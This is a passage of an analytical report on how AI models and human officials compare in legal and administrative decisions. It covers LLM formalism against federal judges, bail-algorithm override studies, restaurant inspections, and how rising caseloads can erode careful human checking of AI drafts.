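| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |
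| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

The judges may have scored 52% by following a rule rather than by guessing. A judge who always applied the law of the accident's location would be right in every Wyoming case and wrong in every South Dakota case, which averages 50%. Spamann and Klerman (2023) found in *Law Matters* that judges who should have used South Dakota's standard tended to follow the older rule about location. This can't fully explain the score, because the judges also made mistakes in Wyoming cases and the difference between the two states was not statistically significant.

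In the car-accident case, sympathy had no detectable effect on the judges or on GPT-5. In the war-crimes case, sympathy had influenced the judges but not the AI, which was one of the main contrasts between them.

### Error or justice

A Washington Post column, excerpted in University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, described the war-crimes result as evidence of either the judges' fallibility or their superior wisdom. Supporters of the first explanation can point out that an appeal court should decide whether the lower court applied the law correctly, and that a pleasant defendant has no better claim to a reversal than an unpleasant one. In the accident case, a party who should have won under South Dakota law could have lost because the judge used the wrong rule.

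The other explanation is that experienced judges know when a rule would produce an injustice and quietly avoid it. Posner and Saran take this possibility seriously because the students were the formalists. If judging improves with experience, judges may learn when to depart from the rules. But students also have an incentive to be formalists, because their examiners reward them for applying precedent, and experience can teach judges bad habits too.

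The accident experiment somewhat supports the idea that judges were pursuing justice. In an earlier abstract for *Law Matters*, Klerman and Spamann (2021) said that many judges had unexpectedly awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to cap damages. A judge who thinks an injured person should be paid in full might well choose whichever state's law allows it.

If that were the main explanation, judges should have departed from the law mostly where it led to the cap. But every judge followed the law in two Wyoming versions, one with the accident in Kansas and the other with it in Nebraska, according to *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, a French report on the study. In these versions, the judges therefore applied whichever state's law the rule required. This is weak evidence, since each version had only seven or eight judges,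 but it counts against a simple preference for full compensation.

The "correct" answer in South Dakota is also open to dispute, because the state applies a standard, which gives judges discretion. In this experiment, a judge who decided that the state where the crash happened had the most significant relationship to it would count as having broken the law, though another lawyer might call the decision defensible. GPT-5's perfect score there shows that it consistently agreed with the researchers' reading of the standard.

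GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout followed the law about as often as the judges did, but this doesn't show that they had acquired the wisdom of experienced judges. How often a judge or a model departs from the law doesn't indicate whether the departures were made for good reasons or out of confusion.

### The official story

University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes an April 2026 lecture in which Posner said that language models turn out to be formalists because they learn from the "official story" of law, meaning the formal reasoning in judicial opinions. A judge who is moved by a defendant's suffering may still write an opinion entirely about precedent. A model trained on a million such opinions would learn that sympathy plays no part in judging. Textbooks give the same impression by presenting an idealised picture in which judges apply the law and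 never make it.

This would explain why asking GPT-4o to predict real judges made so little difference. If legal texts don't show what moves judges, a model that has learned about judges only from those texts will predict them wrongly, and more text of the same kind wouldn't solve the problem. Records of decisions do contain the effects of sympathy, but mixed with the effects of mistakes and irrelevant cues, as the bail studies show.

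Posner and Saran also suggest that the companies' safety training may be responsible, because it seems to include a preference for the rule of law. The two explanations lead to different predictions. If the official story is the cause, models from different companies should reason about law in much the same way, since they learn from largely the same books and rulings.

Leading AI models can disagree sharply about whether to break a contract when paying damages would be cheaper than performing it. Rizner and Krzus, in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, collected 158,388 such decisions from five models. On identical cases, the models' rates of recommending a breach differed by as much as 96 percentage points. Some models apparently treat a contract as a promise to keep, and others as a choice between performing and paying. Legal theorists have argued for both views, so their work contains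 no single answer for the models to learn. Differences this large suggest that each company's own training considerably affects its model's decisions.

A model's answers can also vary with the wording of a question. A US appeals judge asked an AI model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) describes a test of 15 models on 138 similar, invented insurance disputes, with each question worded nine ways. The models' answers were inconsistent across the wordings and correlated poorly with those of ordinary people. Arbel's simulated readers, discussed earlier, came much closer to human judgement, so a model's ability to reproduce ordinary opinion seems to depend a lot on the task. GPT-5's perfect consistency in the accident case does not guarantee that it would give the same answer if a lawyer reworded a question.

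### Models that listen to advocates

Lawyers phrase questions to suit their clients, and a judge is supposed to listen to them. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, point out that this creates a tension. A judge has to be open to argument to give anyone a fair hearing, but if the judge always sides with the better speaker, the choice of lawyer decides the case.

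The researchers tested language models on 15 appeals on which the judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. They reasoned that if competent judges reached opposite conclusions, there was no uncontroversial right answer. One set of models wrote arguments of varying quality for each side, and another set decided the cases after reading some of those arguments. The facts and the law stayed the same, so any change in a model's decisions had to come from the arguments.

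Suppose a model rules for a dismissed worker in 70 of 100 runs when she has the stronger advocate, and in 40 when her employer does. The 30-point gap measures how much the advocates affected the rulings. It doesn't show whether that effect was justified, because a good advocate may find a legal point that the other missed. Suttle and Lillis therefore also examined how much of an argument's persuasiveness came from its legal content and how much from its style, and compared the models' reactions with human experts' ratings of the arguments.

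Models' responses differed significantly depending on whether they heard one advocate or two opposed ones. This matters because most earlier research had a single person or program trying to persuade a model. In that research, larger models and reasoning models were harder to persuade, and models in general were easier to persuade on subjective questions than on factual ones. If the same is true in court, advocacy will have the most influence on hard cases, where judgement is most needed.

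### Human biases in five models

A model that ignores sympathy for a defendant may still have other human biases. In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, Liu (2026) gave five models short stories that differed in one detail, usually ten times each, and compared the effect of that detail with earlier research on people. In one story, the models rated the moral character of a student whose iPad a classmate had broken. In the others, they set damages for discrimination by a famous or an ordinary firm, sentenced a doctor or a receptionist for stealing from patients, and rated the likelihood of a death sentence after testimony from a psychiatric expert from Yale or Ohio State.

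| | Rise in moral rating for being a victim (9-point scale) | Damages from famous firm, as a multiple of ordinary firm's | Extra sentence for the doctor | Rise in death-sentence rating with the Ohio State expert (10-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in earlier research | 0.5 | 3.00 | 0.67 years | 1.5 |
| ChatGPT 5 Instant | 0.9 | 1.98 | 0.17 years | 0.3 |
| ChatGPT 5 Thinking | 1.4 | 1.57 | −0.05 years | 0.6 |
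| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.5 | 2.11 | 1.07 years | 0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.7 | 2.02 | no valid answer | no valid answer |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9 | 3.02 | −0.27 years | 0.1 |

The prestige of the expert's university influenced the models much less than it influenced people, and the firm's fame influenced most of them less too. But all the models rated the student more favourably merely because someone had broken her iPad, and four of them did so by a larger margin than people did.

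Liu also found that the models did not rate a sexual assault victim less favourably for having earlier consented to intimacy, whereas people did. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because only the two ChatGPT models rated both kinds of victim. They gave both the maximum score of 9, so they could not have rated the victim without that history any higher.

Averages also hide a good deal of variation. Gemini's awards in the discrimination case ranged from $20 million to $325 million, and the models' death-sentence ratings ranged from 3 to 9 out of 10. With so few runs, some of the small differences in the table could be due to chance.

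A difference in sentences isn't always clearly a bias, either. A doctor who steals from patients abuses a greater trust than a receptionist does, and a judge might properly take that into account. The extra year the model gave the doctor may reflect prejudice or a defensible judgement about trust, and we can't tell which from the sentences alone.

### A benchmark for good judgement

Agreement with the letter of the law is no better a benchmark than agreement with judges, because a model can match the letter of the law in 100% of cases without detecting those where applying it literally leads to injustice.

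At bail, researchers can at least compare predictions with what happened. The legal correctness of an opinion or the right amount of damages is much harder to measure, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note. For decisions like these, a better test would need cases in which departing from the usual rule is justified and similar cases in which it isn't. A panel could sort them in advance and write down its reasons. The score would then be

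$$J = P(\text{departs} \mid \text{justified}) - P(\text{departs} \mid \text{not justified})$$

A strict formalist never departs from the rule, so scores $0 - 0 = 0$. Someone who departs in 48% of cases, whatever the merits of the case, also scores zero. A judge who departs in 80 of 100 justified cases and only 10 of 100 unjustified ones scores $0.8 - 0.1 = 0.7$. Posner and Saran's experiments can't produce this score for judges or models, because nobody sorted their cases by whether a departure was justified.

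A benefits office could test a model on pairs of late review forms that differ in only one fact. In one version, the claimant was in hospital until the day before the deadline, and in the other, the claimant was on holiday until then. A good decision-maker would treat these two differently, but would treat two hospital cases alike if they differed only in the claimant's job title. The office should also reword the letters and give the better-written argument to each side in turn, since a model that judges the pairs correctly may fail when the writing changes.

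If the panel consists only of judges, the benchmark could go back to measuring agreement with judges, though these judges would have had time to think and had to explain themselves. Including claimants and their advocates would make a shared blind spot, for example about psychiatric illness, less likely. The panel will split on some cases, and the benchmark shouldn't force an answer to them. Those cases can still be used to check whether a model is steady, as Suttle and Lillis did with split appeals.

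Later changes in the law could provide a partial check on the panel. When a higher court overrules a precedent because it was unjust, many lawyers come to think that departing from it in earlier cases would have been justified. Those cases can test a model, provided it wasn't trained on the new ruling, which it could simply repeat. Higher courts make mistakes too, so their rulings can't settle what good judgement is. But if a model identified the injustice without having been trained on the ruling, copying past decisions couldn't explain that result.

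## Do officials add judgement when they decide with a tool's advice?

Few public bodies let a tool make decisions about people on its own. An official usually sees the tool's advice and then decides, and rules requiring human oversight are based on the assumption that this improves the result. When officials follow the advice, an observer can't tell whether they weighed the case or simply agreed. Overrides are better evidence of what officials add, because the decision differs from the tool's advice.

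A judge who releases the woman arrested for shoplifting, against the tool's advice, may believe the hospital story or may just like the look of her. The judge may also accept the score but release her because she has a small child at home, which the score leaves out. That would also be judgement rather than error. Researchers can count how many released people miss court or are arrested again, but they rarely know why the judge released them.

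### Bail judges and the algorithm at equal release rates

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022), the most detailed study of overrides, found that 90% of bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while 10% did better. The journal version gives the same figures. The 2022 draft covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges heard between October 2016 and March 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic city. The city's tool recommended detention in about 16% of cases. Judges released 54% of the people it recommended detaining and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing.

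A judge might override the tool only because she wants to release more people than its designers did. This is a difference in values, so the researchers removed it from the comparison. For each judge, they moved the tool's threshold until it would have released the same share of defendants as she did. They then compared misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest, among the people each would release. Write $M_j$ for the misconduct rate among the people judge $j$ released, and $M_{s(j)}$ for the algorithm's rate at the same release rate. The effect of her overrides is

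$$\Delta_j = M_j - M_{s(j)}$$

If the judge and the algorithm would each release 800 of 1,000 defendants, and 128 of the people she releases commit misconduct compared with 112 of those the algorithm releases, then $\Delta_j$ is 16% minus 14%, or two percentage points. Since both release the same number, the gap comes from choosing different people.

Selective labels make the algorithm's misconduct rate hard to find, because it would release some people whom judges detained. The researchers relied on the court's shift system, which assigned judges to defendants more or less at random. If one judge released everyone, her cases would show the misconduct rate for all defendants. No judge was that lenient, so the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, and extended the line to 100% release. They estimated a misconduct rate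 of 14.7% for all defendants. They then repeated this for defendants below various scores to find the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate.

On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Judges detained 17% of defendants, yet 15.9% of the people they released committed misconduct, which is higher than the estimated rate if they had released everyone. The researchers calculated that 69% of judges would have done better by choosing at random.

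That last figure depends heavily on how it is calculated. It ranged from 41% to 92% under other ways of estimating the missing outcomes. It fell to 8% when the researchers counted only people released without money bail, although nearly all judges still did worse than the algorithm. The tool never recommended money bail, but judges imposed it in about 47% of cases. A judge who sets bail has to guess whether the defendant can pay it, and bad guesses may explain much of the apparent randomness and therefore part of the failure.

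### What the better judges noticed

The researchers divided the judges into a stronger and a weaker group. Both groups overrode the tool about equally often, and for defendants with similar scores and records. Both also detained more people on probation or parole than the scores justified. The groups therefore probably differed in how they used information that the tool didn't have.

To test this, Angelova and colleagues trained a model to imitate each group's decisions from the recorded facts. The stronger judges did better than the model that imitated them, which suggests that when they departed from their usual pattern, they used helpful information missing from the record, such as a lawyer's account of a defendant's local ties. The weaker judges did worse than the model that imitated them. In the New York bail study, a model that copied judges had also done better than the judges. The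 mid-Atlantic results suggest that this kind of average can hide a minority of judges who have good unrecorded reasons for their decisions. The researchers couldn't observe those reasons directly, so this part of their evidence is only suggestive.

The evidence is clearer that the stronger judges ignored recent violent cases when deciding unrelated ones. In the four shifts after judges heard the case of a defendant accused of a homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release, the weaker judges' release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the stronger judges' rate barely changed. Across all judges, the rate fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than one point for white defendants. Misconduct rates hardly changed, so the judges don't seem to have picked out riskier people for the extra detentions.

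Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half, so the differences were not just luck. Experience, sex and political party did not predict which judges were stronger, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group. A court could in principle give more freedom to judges with a good record of overrides, but it would first need to be sure that misconduct is the right way to measure that record.

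### Mercy that counts as a mistake

The measure used in this study is closer to the institution's legal purpose than most. The city's law required judges to release most defendants while minimising misconduct, and to consider a defendant's circumstances only if they were relevant to the risk of misconduct. A judge who released a defendant just to spare their family would have been acting outside this mandate.

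Many people would call it good judgement to release a sole carer rather than someone who poses less risk, but the comparison would count it as a mistake. Suppose a judge and the algorithm would each release 800 of 1,000 defendants, but the judge releases 100 sole carers who have a 30% risk and detains 100 other people who have a 20% risk, while the algorithm does the reverse. The judge's choices would lead to ten more expected cases of misconduct than the algorithm's, so $\Delta_j$ is 1.25 percentage points, about half the average gap in the study. Under the weights used earlier, with $L = 4W$ and $W$ tripled for carers, releasing the carers leads to $120W$ of expected harm from misconduct, while detaining them would lead to $210W$ from needless detention. For the other 100 people, release and detention each lead to $80W$ of expected harm. The judge's choices therefore lead to $90W$ less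 total harm than the algorithm's, even though the judge appears unskilled in the results.

Angelova and colleagues checked whether the weaker judges were pursuing other aims. Judges who did badly overall also did badly among defendants of the same race, age group, education or seriousness of charge. If they had only been favouring some groups for release, they should have matched the algorithm within each group. They weren't sacrificing accuracy for racial fairness either, because stronger judges tended to do better on both. None of these checks covers care duties. But mercy can't explain why a judge would detain more people after hearing about a stranger's crime, so at least some of the gap with the algorithm must be error.

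### Showing a judge the score at random

Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a lottery determined whether the judge would see the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) and its recommendation in a given case. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 70% of cases when the judge had not seen it and in 75.5% when the judge had, so most of the agreement would have occurred anyway.

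The lottery also helps with the missing outcomes. Suppose each half of the lottery contains 700 defendants who would behave if released without cash bail. The judge releases 500 of them in one half and 520 in the other. The researchers can't identify the remaining defendants, who would have behaved but were given cash bail, but there must be 200 in the first half and 180 in the second. An increase in correct releases therefore means an equal decrease in needless bail.

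By this method, showing the judge the recommendation made no significant difference to the number of errors of either kind. The judge also did not become better at choosing when to override it. The earlier paper on the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, found hints that the advice made the judge more lenient towards women whatever their risk, and stricter towards men with high scores. If this effect is real, the judge weighed the same advice differently depending on the defendant's sex. Both papers use interim data, which in the later paper covers about 40% of the enrolled cases.

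Following the recommendation in every case would have led to more needless cash bail. When deciding without the advice, the judge was more lenient than the tool in 195 cases and harsher in 89. The judge's decisions were clearly better if needless cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed court date. If the concern is violent crime, they were better even if needless bail is only about a third as bad as a new offence. The results were inconclusive when needless bail was given less weight, and the researchers found no weight at which the tool alone was clearly better.

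This result is compatible with the mid-Atlantic one because the studies compare different things. Angelova and colleagues let the algorithm release as many people as each judge did, so they tested only whether the algorithm or the judge ranked defendants better. The Dane County researchers kept the tool's own threshold, which was stricter than the judge's. A tool can rank people better than a judge and still give worse advice because its designers set too strict a threshold. Changing the threshold would fix this, but until someone does, it is useful for judges to override the tool.

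In Utah, judges were harsher than the tool. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial of the same tool with 9,855 cases in four counties. Where the PSA recommended release without cash bail, judges imposed it anyway in about 80% of cases when they had not seen the advice and about 72% when they had. These judges worked from paper files, without a hearing or a statement from the defendant or a lawyer. In overriding the tool, they could draw on the police officer's account of the arrest, a search of criminal records and their own values, but nobody was present to mention the hospital or the child. How much judgement officials can add depends partly on what they can find out under the procedure.

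Imai and colleagues also question the usual way of counting errors, since bail may make no difference to what a defendant does. They distinguish four kinds of defendant:

| | No new arrest if bail is imposed | New arrest if bail is imposed |
|---|---|---|
| **No new arrest if released** | Safe: bail is needless | Backlash: bail makes things worse |
| **New arrest if released** | Preventable: bail works | Hopeless: bail makes no difference |

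If a study counts only new arrests, bail for a defendant who would not have been arrested anyway looks as successful as bail that prevents an arrest. Imai and colleagues let a court add a penalty, which they call regret, for bail that turns out to have been unnecessary. Whether the PSA improved Utah judges' decisions then depended on the penalties chosen. The more heavily a court penalises cash bail, the wider the range of cases in which decisions made with the advice are better, because the advice made judges more lenient. With other penalties, the results favoured judges without the advice or were ambiguous.

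This is a better measure than re-arrest alone because it includes the effect of bail on people who didn't need it. But it still gives every defendant in the same category the same weight. Imai and colleagues point out that a court could vary the weights with a defendant's characteristics, which would let it account for the sole carer, but they left this out to keep the method simple.

### Sentencing advice in Virginia

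The problem is greater at sentencing, where the law allows several aims. Besides simulating Virginia's sentencing tool, Stevenson and Doleac studied how judges there used its advice. Judges often departed from it, and its influence faded over time. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024) describes a similar pattern in Kentucky bail decisions, where an earlier study by Stevenson found that judges' use of risk scores rose sharply, then fell as much when administrators' support waned. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their review that such tools have so far had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing decisions, and that there is little evidence about when overrides help.

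Judges who depart from Virginia's advice may be weighing blame as well as the risk of reoffending. Young offenders reoffend more often, so being 19 raises a person's score. But a judge may treat youth as a reason for a shorter sentence, regarding a 19-year-old as less to blame than a man of 40 who committed the same burglary. Angelova and colleagues chose to study bail partly because of this difficulty, noting that sentencing tools often cover only some of the aims that judges may lawfully pursue. A higher reoffending rate among people who benefited from overrides would therefore not be enough to show that judges were wrong to be lenient.

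### Restaurant inspections in Boston

Restaurant inspection should be an easier test, because an inspector choosing where to go next has no defendant to punish or pity. In *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms*, Kim, Glaeser and colleagues (2023) studied a pilot in a city inspections department and found that algorithms predicted violations much better than inspectors did, but that this did not lead to better decisions. Earlier drafts of the paper give detailed figures and identify the city as Boston.

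*How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms?* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2019) describes the pilot, which ran for eight weeks from 1 February 2016. Inspectors first ranked the restaurants in their area in the order they thought best. A simple algorithm ranked the same restaurants by their average number of past violations, and a more complex one used past violations together with reviews and other information from the website Yelp. Every two weeks, each inspector received a list that mixed the top 15 restaurants from each ranking in random order. The department called this a "new way of doing inspections" and did not say that algorithms had helped produce the lists.

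The department gave one point for each minor fault, such as standing water, two for each critical violation, such as fruit flies, and five for each direct risk of food-borne illness, such as poor refrigeration.

| Source of the recommendation | Average points found per inspection | Share of recommended restaurants inspected |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors' own ranking | 8.2 | 61% |
| Simple algorithm | 12.2 | 32% |
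| Algorithm with Yelp data | 12.7 | 31% |

The places the algorithms chose had about 50% more violations than those the inspectors chose, but inspectors were only half as likely to visit them. The difference between the two algorithms was too small to distinguish from chance, so the department could have gained most of the benefit by averaging its own records.

A rough calculation shows how many points inspectors missed by overriding the rankings. Suppose each ranking supplied 100 different restaurants. At the rates in the table, inspectors would make 124 visits and find about 1,284 points. If they had instead visited all 100 restaurants on the simple algorithm's list and 24 on the other algorithm's, they would have found about 1,525, or 19% more. This assumes that the restaurants they skipped were as bad as the ones they visited. The researchers had no inspection results for the skipped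 restaurants, but when they checked, they found little evidence that inspectors' selective visits explained all of the algorithms' advantage.

Inspectors may have had other good reasons for overriding the recommendations. *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms*, a later draft by Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, tested whether the overrides reduced travel, reached restaurants that were overdue for a visit, or gave priority to serious violations or popular restaurants. It found little evidence of improvement on any of these. Friendship with owners is an unlikely explanation, since inspectors move to a new area every two years. Some evidence suggests that inspectors rejected recommendations that conflicted with their own rules of thumb about which restaurants are dirty. In the published version, Kim and colleagues say that inspectors were partly considering the department's other aims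 but did not achieve better results on them overall.

Outside the courts, this is the strongest evidence against overrides, because the researchers looked for other benefits and didn't find them. But their list was incomplete. The algorithms sent inspectors to more restaurants serving ethnic cuisine and fewer chains, and some inspection departments told the researchers that they were sensitive to such targeting. An inspector who skipped a family-run noodle shop after being sent to several others might have been thinking about fairness, which the later draft's four tests would not have detected.

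Violations are also only a proxy for illness, which the department exists to prevent, and counting them misses any effect a visit has in keeping a clean restaurant clean. But the five-point weight for illness risks makes the measure fairly close to that purpose, and nobody has shown that the inspectors' own choices deterred more violations. On this evidence, their discretion mostly made the predictions less useful.

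Workers who screen calls to a child maltreatment hotline have done better. Angelova and colleagues cite a study by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, which found that these workers were more likely to override a recommendation when the software had miscalculated the score. Catching such errors is a modest form of judgement, but it is one of the main reasons for having a person review the recommendation.

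### Scores as cover

All these studies infer officials' reasons from results. Esthappan instead asked judges directly, interviewing 27 of them in four large American courts between July 2022 and July 2023, and also watched 50 hours of hearings in one court. The judges' answers suggest a motive other than insight into the defendant or random error.

Judges relied on scores most when they had no time. One said that if he ran into court without having read a file, he would go straight to the score. Another found scores useful only when very high or very low. Several disregarded the scores when they thought a charge was especially serious. Esthappan saw one judge detain a man with a low score because the man had carried a gun with an extended magazine, which the tool didn't take into account.

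The judges also worried about their own position. In one county they spoke of a local newspaper rule, which meant avoiding any decision that might be in the paper the next day. A judge who releases someone who then hurts a person may face a public outcry or lose an election, but needless detention carries no comparable risk because nobody learns what the defendant would have done. Judges therefore cited the score when it supported a decision they expected people to dislike. When the score didn't support the decision, they said "despite the" score and gave other reasons. Esthappan concludes that scores help judges justify harsh decisions while keeping their discretion.

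The same motive can also favour leniency. One judge admitted to citing a low score when a victim wanted the defendant locked up. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive an explicit recommendation. Recommendations of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright thinks the recommendations may have reduced the blame judges face for a lenient decision, since they can point to official advice if the defendant reoffends. If so, some of the apparent effect of information on judges comes from this protection against blame.

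People don't always know or admit why they decide as they do, which limits what interviews can show, and Esthappan did not measure what happened to the defendants. But the interviews show how much outcome studies can miss. One judge described dismissing a high score for a 62-year-old charged with possessing 0.1 grams of crack cocaine, because the score reflected a long criminal record. If police arrest him again for possession a month later, any study that measures errors by re-arrest will count his release as one. The judge might know that and still think electronic monitoring excessive for such a small offence.

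### A study that could tell mercy from error

Existing data can't show whether a judge misread a defendant's risk or accepted it for a good reason, because the record contains the decision but not the judge's beliefs. In a better study, judges would write down their own estimate of the risk before seeing the tool's score, then make the decision and give a reason for any override. This is feasible, since judges in Essex County wrote down such forecasts in the 1970s.

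Take a group of defendants whom the tool puts at 40% risk and recommends detaining, but whom judges release. The judges' estimates and the actual outcomes would show what kind of override had taken place:

| Judges' average estimate | Misconduct after release | What the override was |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15% | A correct prediction, based on facts the tool lacked |
| 15% | 40% | A mistaken prediction |
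| 40% | 40% | A decision to accept the risk for some other reason |

The third row includes both mercy and favouritism, so a panel would read the judges' reasons and say whether the law allows each one, without knowing the judges' names or what the defendants went on to do. Researchers would also check whether each judge applied a reason consistently. For example, a judge who releases well-dressed carers but detains shabbily dressed ones is not really responding to care duties. To test for concern about reputation, the court could announce the tool's recommendation in open court in randomly chosen cases. If judges followed lenient advice more often when the public heard it, they would be using it partly to protect themselves from criticism.

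Harsh overrides are harder to assess, because no one can see how a detained person would have behaved if released. The court could send a random half of these cases to a second judge the same day. The second judge would release some of those defendants, and their behaviour would supply part of the missing evidence. A large court would soon have enough cases. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges made roughly 3,000 lenient overrides in less than three and a half years.

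An inspections department could run a simpler version. Inspectors would choose a reason whenever they skipped a recommended restaurant, and colleagues would visit a random sample of the skipped ones. If inspectors usually skipped restaurants because they looked clean, the visits would show whether the inspectors were right. If they usually did so because the list kept sending them to the same immigrant neighbourhood, counting violations couldn't show whether they were right, and the department would have to decide how much fairness between restaurants matters.

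A court could also use the results to decide what to change. If most overrides were mistaken predictions, the court would have good reason to limit them or to train the judges who make them. If judges mostly overrode the tool to accept a known risk for reasons the panel approved, the 90% figure would greatly overstate how often judges go wrong, and the court could add those reasons to the tool's objective. In a city whose law forbids judges to consider a defendant's family, only the legislature could add family to the objective.

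## Does pressure for speed and savings push judgement out?

Officials can improve on a tool's advice only if they have time to examine the case, and public bodies often buy a tool because they are short of time. Critics fear a gradual process that could remove judgement without anyone deciding to remove it:

1. A public body has a backlog and buys a tool to clear it.
2. The tool speeds up part of the work, so managers expect each official to finish more cases.
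3. Officials have less time for each case.
4. They stop checking the tool's output and simply approve it.
5. After years of approving, they lose the skill to see when the tool is wrong.

No step makes the next one inevitable, since managers could, for example, leave the quota alone.

The open caseload of the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes in England and Wales, doubled between 2019 and 2025, according to Legal Futures' *Senior judge warns AI could compromise judicial independence*. The justice secretary, David Lammy, has presented AI as part of the answer. Legal Cheek's *Justice Sec Lammy unveils AI courts plan to tackle criminal case backlog* (2026) lists plans for software to transcribe hearings, summarise judgments and schedule cases. By June he had added AI legal assistants for the Crown Court and AI tools for judges, according to Computer Weekly's *Lammy announces AI legal assistants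 for Crown Courts at London Tech Week* (2026). England has not simply chosen software over judges, because transcription and scheduling leave the decision to the judge and the government has also promised record funding.

Sharp (2026), one of England's most senior judges, nevertheless warned in her lecture *Without Fear or Favour* that the judiciary's constitutional role could come second to "managerial objectives" if AI is seen mainly as a tool for efficiency. Rozenberg reports the warning in *Intelligence v Independence*.

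AI may also increase the number of claims that courts have to decide. In a speech, UK Supreme Court justice Briggs (2026) predicts a "tsunami" of small and medium-sized civil claims from people without lawyers. If AI helps people file claims as fast as it helps courts decide them, judges could face the same backlog with less time for each case.

### How US agencies justify their AI

American federal agencies publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses, which grew from 710 entries in 2023 to 3,611 in 2025. For *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026) closely read the entries for 268 uses that agencies had at some point classed as affecting, or presumed to affect, people's rights or safety. The agencies justified these uses mostly by gains in time, cost, workload, accuracy or consistency, and only a few mentioned equity or fairness.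 One Justice Department office wrote that it used AI to summarise complaints from the public because it had limited staff.

The researchers count accuracy and consistency as part of efficiency, although a correct decision benefits a claimant in ways beyond speed. Their finding therefore doesn't mean that agencies care only about cost. Many entries also described faster processing as a way to get people their benefits sooner. But even entries that noted a tension between efficiency and rights presented the two as compatible without explaining how.

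The inventories contain much less about the people who are supposed to check the output. Agencies reported established training for operators in only 18.1% of the high-impact uses for which they had to answer the question. The 2025 questionnaire also no longer included a question about whether the AI could act without direct human involvement. In 2024, agencies classed 272 uses as affecting rights or safety. A year later, 44 of these fell outside the high-impact category, so agencies no longer had to report on monitoring or appeals for them. If staff in one of these offices had begun approving the AI's output without really checking it, the public could hardly learn this from the inventory.

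### The arithmetic of a doubled caseload

In an invented benefits office, an officer decides 20 claims in a seven-hour day and gets one wrong. The office then buys a tool that drafts each decision, and one draft in ten is wrong. A careful check takes 15 minutes and catches 80% of the wrong drafts. A glance takes three minutes and catches 10%. If the officer has $c$ claims and checks $x$ of them carefully, her 420 minutes run out when

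$$15x + 3(c-x) = 420$$

With 20 claims she can check every draft and still have two hours to spare. With 40 she can check 25, and with 80 only 15.

| Claims per day | Checked carefully | Drafts corrected | Wrong decisions sent out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, before the tool | – | – | 1 (5%) |
| 20, with the tool | 20 | 8% | 0.4 (2%) |
| 40, with the tool | 25 | 5.4% | 1.85 (4.6%) |
| 80, with the tool | 15 | 2.3% | 6.15 (7.7%) |

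If the caseload stays at 20, the tool more than halves the error rate. If the caseload doubles to 40, the officer is about as accurate as she was without the tool, and people get their decisions much sooner, which many claimants might accept. If it doubles again to 80, she makes more mistakes than she did without the tool, both in total and as a share of her decisions.

Her manager may not notice. The number of claims cleared keeps rising, and the share of drafts she corrects falls from 8% to 2.3%. The manager could conclude that the tool has improved and raise the quota again. To find out whether officers are still checking, the office could slip a few drafts it knows to be wrong into each week's work and count how many they catch. It would correct any they miss before a letter goes out.

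Vos expects that a judge shown 1,000 machine decisions would also drift towards approving them. But officials don't always drift this way, and judges in Virginia paid less attention to risk scores as the years passed. A risk score is easier to ignore than a finished draft, which saves an official work only if they use it.

### Lord Sales on losing the skill to disagree

Lord Sales, deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, made his version of the argument at a November conference on AI and the legal profession. Hilborne (2026) gives the fullest account in *Sales*. Sales's argument depends on how people acquire professional judgement, so it would apply even in a court that never raised anyone's quota.

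Junior lawyers learn by doing dull work, such as reading 50 cases until they can sense which ones matter, or writing a note that a senior colleague criticises in detail. A firm that gives this work to AI may become more productive this year but find in ten years that it has trained nobody. Sales thinks judges' critical faculties will likewise "atrophy" if machines do their research, analysis and writing. Courts would then insist that a human check every AI judgment while removing the training people need to do so.

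The Bulgarian news report *AI искове, AI съдия* describes a Supreme Court justice's view that automation bias grows as AI becomes more reliable, until the human in the loop does little more than approve the AI's output. Legal Cheek's *AI risks de-skilling the next generation of lawyers, warns Supreme Court justice* (2026) reports his fear that, in the long run, people will "gradually lose the ability to know whether it has got the answer wrong".

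In the invented office, suppose that years of glancing at drafts reduce the share of errors an officer catches in a careful check from 80% to 50%. At 40 claims a day, her error rate rises from 4.6% to 6.5%, although neither the tool nor the quota has changed. Cutting her caseload to 20 would only return the office to the 5% error rate it had before it bought the tool. A manager can give her back the time in a day, but that would not restore her skill.

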